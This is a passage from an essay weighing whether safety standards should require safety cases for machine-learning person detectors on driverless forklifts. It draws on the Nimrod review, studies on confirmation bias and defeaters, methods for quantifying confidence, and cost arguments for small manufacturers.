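5. The benefit exceeds the cost.

The evidence is good for the claims about the standards and much weaker for the claims about safety cases.

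### Rules that work without an argument

ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 rest on experience with conventional controls, which does not extend to trained detectors. An opponent of requiring a safety case can answer that rules often work even when nobody can explain why. The best example is DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which sets objectives for each stage of development but does not require an explicit safety argument. Rushby's slides, *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, report no incidents due to flaws in how aircraft software implements its requirements, but add that "we don't really know why" the standard works. The opponent can argue from this example that forklifts may not need an explicit safety argument either.

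Rushby draws the opposite lesson, arguing that because nobody knows why DO-178C works, it is difficult to predict whether it will still work for unmanned aircraft and new ways of developing software. Also, the evidence that the standard works comes from its record in service, and trained person detectors have no such record.

The objection is valid for some machines. If a conventional laser scanner still protects everyone, the implicit argument holds. Standards should therefore require a safety case only for learned components whose errors could cause harm despite the machine's conventional safety devices.

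### A table for learned components

A committee could write tables of measures for training data, model selection and testing, with stricter measures at each higher SIL. Adler and Klaes argue that these measures should be as effective as the ordinary software measures for the same SIL, but that nobody has measured how effective those are.

It seems unfair to reject new tables for a weakness that the old ones share, although the old ones have decades of use behind them. For trained models, developers have instead measured error rates, which are discouraging. Even the best rate that Adler and Klaes give for common tasks, one error in a thousand, falls short of SIL 4.

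A comparison with SIL 4 overstates the gap for machines, because IEC 62061 goes no higher than SIL 3. Such a model would be on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for a function that is rarely needed. But as the earlier calculation showed, it is still far too unreliable for the forklift, which needs its detector about once an hour.

TS 22440 may still produce a useful table, and the committee could improve it as results come in. Safety cases could help collect those results, although Adler and Klaes concede that writing arguments does not generate test data.

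### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In a speech on safety cases, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, in an independent role. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case missed the key dangers. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they took for granted what the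 safety case was supposed to establish.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, and an independent company was involved, but the fire risk still went unnoticed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to require safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod review's phrase "culture of paper safety" to describe organisations whose staff write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

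Haddon-Cave, however, blamed the way people had prepared this safety case. According to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. That may well be right, but he had the advantage of knowing where to look for the fire risk, which people preparing a careful case before the accident would not have had.

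### Confirmation bias

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and author of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main worry is confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists two related criticisms from Leveson and the Nimrod review, that companies often write the case after they have finished the design, too late to influence it, and that they treat it as paperwork.

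Confirmation bias could easily affect the forklift's supplier when it chooses which encounters to count, but the bias can affect other methods too. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the system safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the engineers who check aircraft designs on the aviation authority's behalf do not suffer from it "in spades". Another participant considered it a natural human failing that affects every kind of regulation. The bias probably does more damage in a safety case than in a checklist, because a builder who fills in a checklist also wants to pass but has less freedom to choose the evidence.

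Hawkins proposes changing how engineers write the safety case. After each layer of the argument, they look for reasons why it could be wrong and deal with these before they continue. In a simplified example of an insulin pump, the engineers start from the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, but try to find out whether it is true. The example cannot show whether the method reduces bias in practice.

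There is some evidence that looking for objections to a safety case is productive. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the objection that there may be wind shear higher up. They documented such objections for two systems and report that this exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in the reasoning. They have not yet studied how other people use the method.

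*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) analyses 171 AI-generated objections to two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control (317 nodes) and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider (506 nodes). One objection was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the cruise control's radar and machine learning system, so its failures might be unpredictable. The human analysts considered this objection reasonable but its explanation generic.

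These counts are of objections, which were not confirmed as defects. Explicit arguments plausibly expose more gaps, because an engineer can hardly object to reasoning that a compliance file doesn't state. But someone has to look for the gaps, so a standard that requires a safety case should also require a search for them.

### What the ExamAI workshop found

Adler and Klaes presented their proposal at a workshop of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. The participants came from industry, the statutory accident insurers, commissions for work safety and standardisation, and working groups on AI and safety. The published summary gives no votes or head counts, and its authors were reporting on their own proposal. They were nevertheless frank about the difficulties:

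- Different auditors should reach the same verdict on the same case, but there are no agreed criteria for this. One existing framework defines how to assess a case but not when to accept it.
- Writing or auditing a case for an AI safety function takes expertise in both safety and data science. Specialists in either field are scarce, and people with a strong background in both are extremely rare.
- Trade secrets would make it hard for suppliers, manufacturers and operators to review one another's parts of a joint case.
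- A checklist can be cheaper, although a safety case lets a company concentrate on what actually contributes to safety.

An experiment supports the worry about consistency. Cyra and Górski, who had developed a method for scoring arguments, asked 31 master's students to judge how well premises supported a conclusion. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a five-step scale. Experienced assessors might do better, but two of them are unlikely to agree on every borderline case.

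For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Most relied on reviews by colleagues, on looking for objections, and on checklists. They complained about extra work, poor guidance and subjective results, and had little faith in numerical scores.

### Can a formula replace the reviewer's judgement?

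Several researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. An analyst typically assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these numbers into one for the top claim. If this worked, two auditors with the same evidence would be much more likely to agree.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. For nine techniques, they found a case with an implausible result. The other three had no example they could reproduce or usefully change.

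One technique scores the support for a safety claim at 0.801 when the argument covers 21 hazards with good evidence throughout. When the evidence for one hazard collapses, the score drops only to 0.765, and the technique still rates the argument as acceptable. In another technique, lowering the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe from 90% to 86%.

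A simple average would fail in the same way for the forklift. Suppose a reviewer scores the claim about missed people at 0.1 and the other four main claims at 0.9 each. The average is 0.74, which looks acceptable even though nobody has shown that the detector finds people reliably enough.

Graydon and Holloway criticise techniques that put a number on confidence in an argument. They conclude that, without strong and direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, there is "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" to decide which critical systems to deploy. A measured miss rate, such as one person missed in 60,000 encounters, is a different kind of number because testers get it by counting.

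*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) later presented a method that avoids these counterexamples. Their earlier approach multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, so five claims at 95% each gave only 77% for the claim above them. They no longer recommend it for general use, because the top claim always scored very low, almost regardless of the argument. The new method accounts for how the claims relate, for example whether they support the same conclusion in different ways. Reviewers still have to check the logic and look for objections before they calculate anything. The method is an improvement, but avoiding known errors does not show that its scores predict which systems are safe.

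Reviewers therefore have to use judgement, and they will sometimes disagree. This is only a limited objection to safety cases, because someone has to judge the forklift's detector anyway. Assessors who disagree about a written argument are unlikely to agree more often if they get only the test reports. Software can also do some of the routine checking. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores whether language models can review assurance cases against the GSN standard's criteria, for example by finding circular arguments.

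### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of accidents or defects with and without safety cases, in machinery or any other industry. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who worked for Britain's offshore regulator, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. But the data Wilkinson cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show whether accidents fell when safety cases were introduced.

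Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review collected perceptions and did not count hazards or accidents.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed GSN, a notation for safety cases, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied entirely on interviews and existing literature.

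Better studies are hard to do because accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and found only six safety arguments with recorded objections, including the research team's own.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study that could help answer the question by comparing three ways of assuring aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the usual DO-178C documents. The researchers would first measure how well engineers understood the software's contribution to hazards, then count safety events over five years. One plausible result, they suggest, is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for an airliner's wheel brakes but reduces safety events for an unmanned aircraft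 that taxis by itself. The press is comparable to the wheel brakes, and the forklift to the unmanned aircraft.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most safety activities have never been properly tested to see whether they are worth their cost. This includes the measures in the existing standards, so the lack of evidence for safety cases does not favour the alternatives.

### What the money could buy instead

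Safety cases can be very expensive. Consultancy fees for the Nimrod aircraft's second safety case exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A forklift is much simpler, and its builder would need most of the tests even without a safety case, but someone would still have to write and review the argument.

Suppose the safety case takes 300 hours. In that time, the detector's supplier could stage another 36,000 encounters, one every 30 seconds. If the detector missed nobody in these or in the 3,000 already staged, the results would support a limit of about one miss in 13,000 encounters instead of one in 1,000. That is a large gain, although still short of one in 60,000. But encounters staged in open aisles would be of little use for the marked stretches, and someone who has written out the argument is more likely to notice this before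 the tests begin.

The cost per machine also depends on how many machines the company sells. If a safety case costs €100,000, it adds €100 to the price of each truck for a company that sells 1,000, and €5,000 for a company that sells 20. The benefit may well exceed the cost for a large supplier, but this is doubtful for a small builder who has to write the case alone.

### Alternatives for a small manufacturer

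A hypothetical company builds 20 driverless forklifts a year and employs one safety engineer. The table compares requiring the company to design its own safety case with four alternatives.

| Rule | What the company gains | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case of its own design | Freedom to justify an unusual truck | Finding people who can write it |
| New tables of measures by SIL | A list of tasks that it can plan and price | Knowing whether the list is enough for its customers' warehouses |
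| Mandatory conventional supervision | The familiar ISO 13849 process, with no need for data scientists | Accepting a slower truck |
| Notified-body review without a prescribed argument | An outside opinion and a certificate | Predicting what evidence will satisfy the reviewer |
| Standard argument template for driverless trucks | Most of the structure and a list of likely objections | Filling it with evidence for this truck |

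New tables would suit the company best from day to day, because it could buy a certified detector and follow the instructions. But if the committee chose the wrong measures, every builder would repeat the mistake, and a company with one safety engineer would be unlikely to notice.

Mandatory supervision gives the strongest protection, as long as the scanner covers every place where the truck could hit someone. The truck would have to drive slowly past boxes that stick out into the aisle, but many warehouses could accept that. Requiring supervision for every machine would also exclude detectors that might one day protect people better than scanners do.

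When a standard requires review by a notified body but prescribes no safety argument, small companies benefit less from the flexibility than large ones. A large manufacturer can pay specialists to find out what the reviewer wants and can afford a second attempt. A small one may have to write an argument anyway, because the reviewer asks for it, and would have no model to follow.

A template would provide that model. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that templates vary in how much they leave to the user. In a template for a will, a lawyer has already done the thinking and the user fills in the details, while a word processor template handles routine matters and leaves the thinking to the author. For learned components, they want a template that gives the author a structure and explains the issues and how to adapt it. Their template for a monitored system includes three guards, which check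 the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the forklift, these could check that the light is within the tested range, that the camera works and that the truck is keeping to its speed limit.

The committee for ISO 3691-4 could write such a template for driverless trucks. Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could fix the first steps of the argument and turn the resulting claims into requirements, and a standards committee could do the same. The committee could require the builder to show that the truck needs the learned component, and it could set a maximum miss rate. Auditors would then have fewer reasons to disagree. Small companies might still have little influence on the template, because they can rarely spare staff for committee work. Adler and Klaes therefore recommend public support for standardisation, along with experimental spaces where companies can try out safety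 cases.

A company could also copy the template without thinking and produce a safety case like the Nimrod aircraft's. To make this harder, the template should include questions that have no standard answer, such as how the builder tried to make the detector miss someone and what happened.

A template of this kind is the most defensible requirement. Trucks with adequate conventional supervision would continue to follow ISO 13849. Where people depend on the learned component for their safety, the builder would complete the argument and an independent reviewer would check it. The justification is that no committee yet has enough experience with trained detectors to do the builder's reasoning in advance. Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents, so the requirement cannot be justified on that ground. Until a committee writes such a template, a company with one safety engineer will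 usually do better to let the scanner protect people and accept a slower truck.
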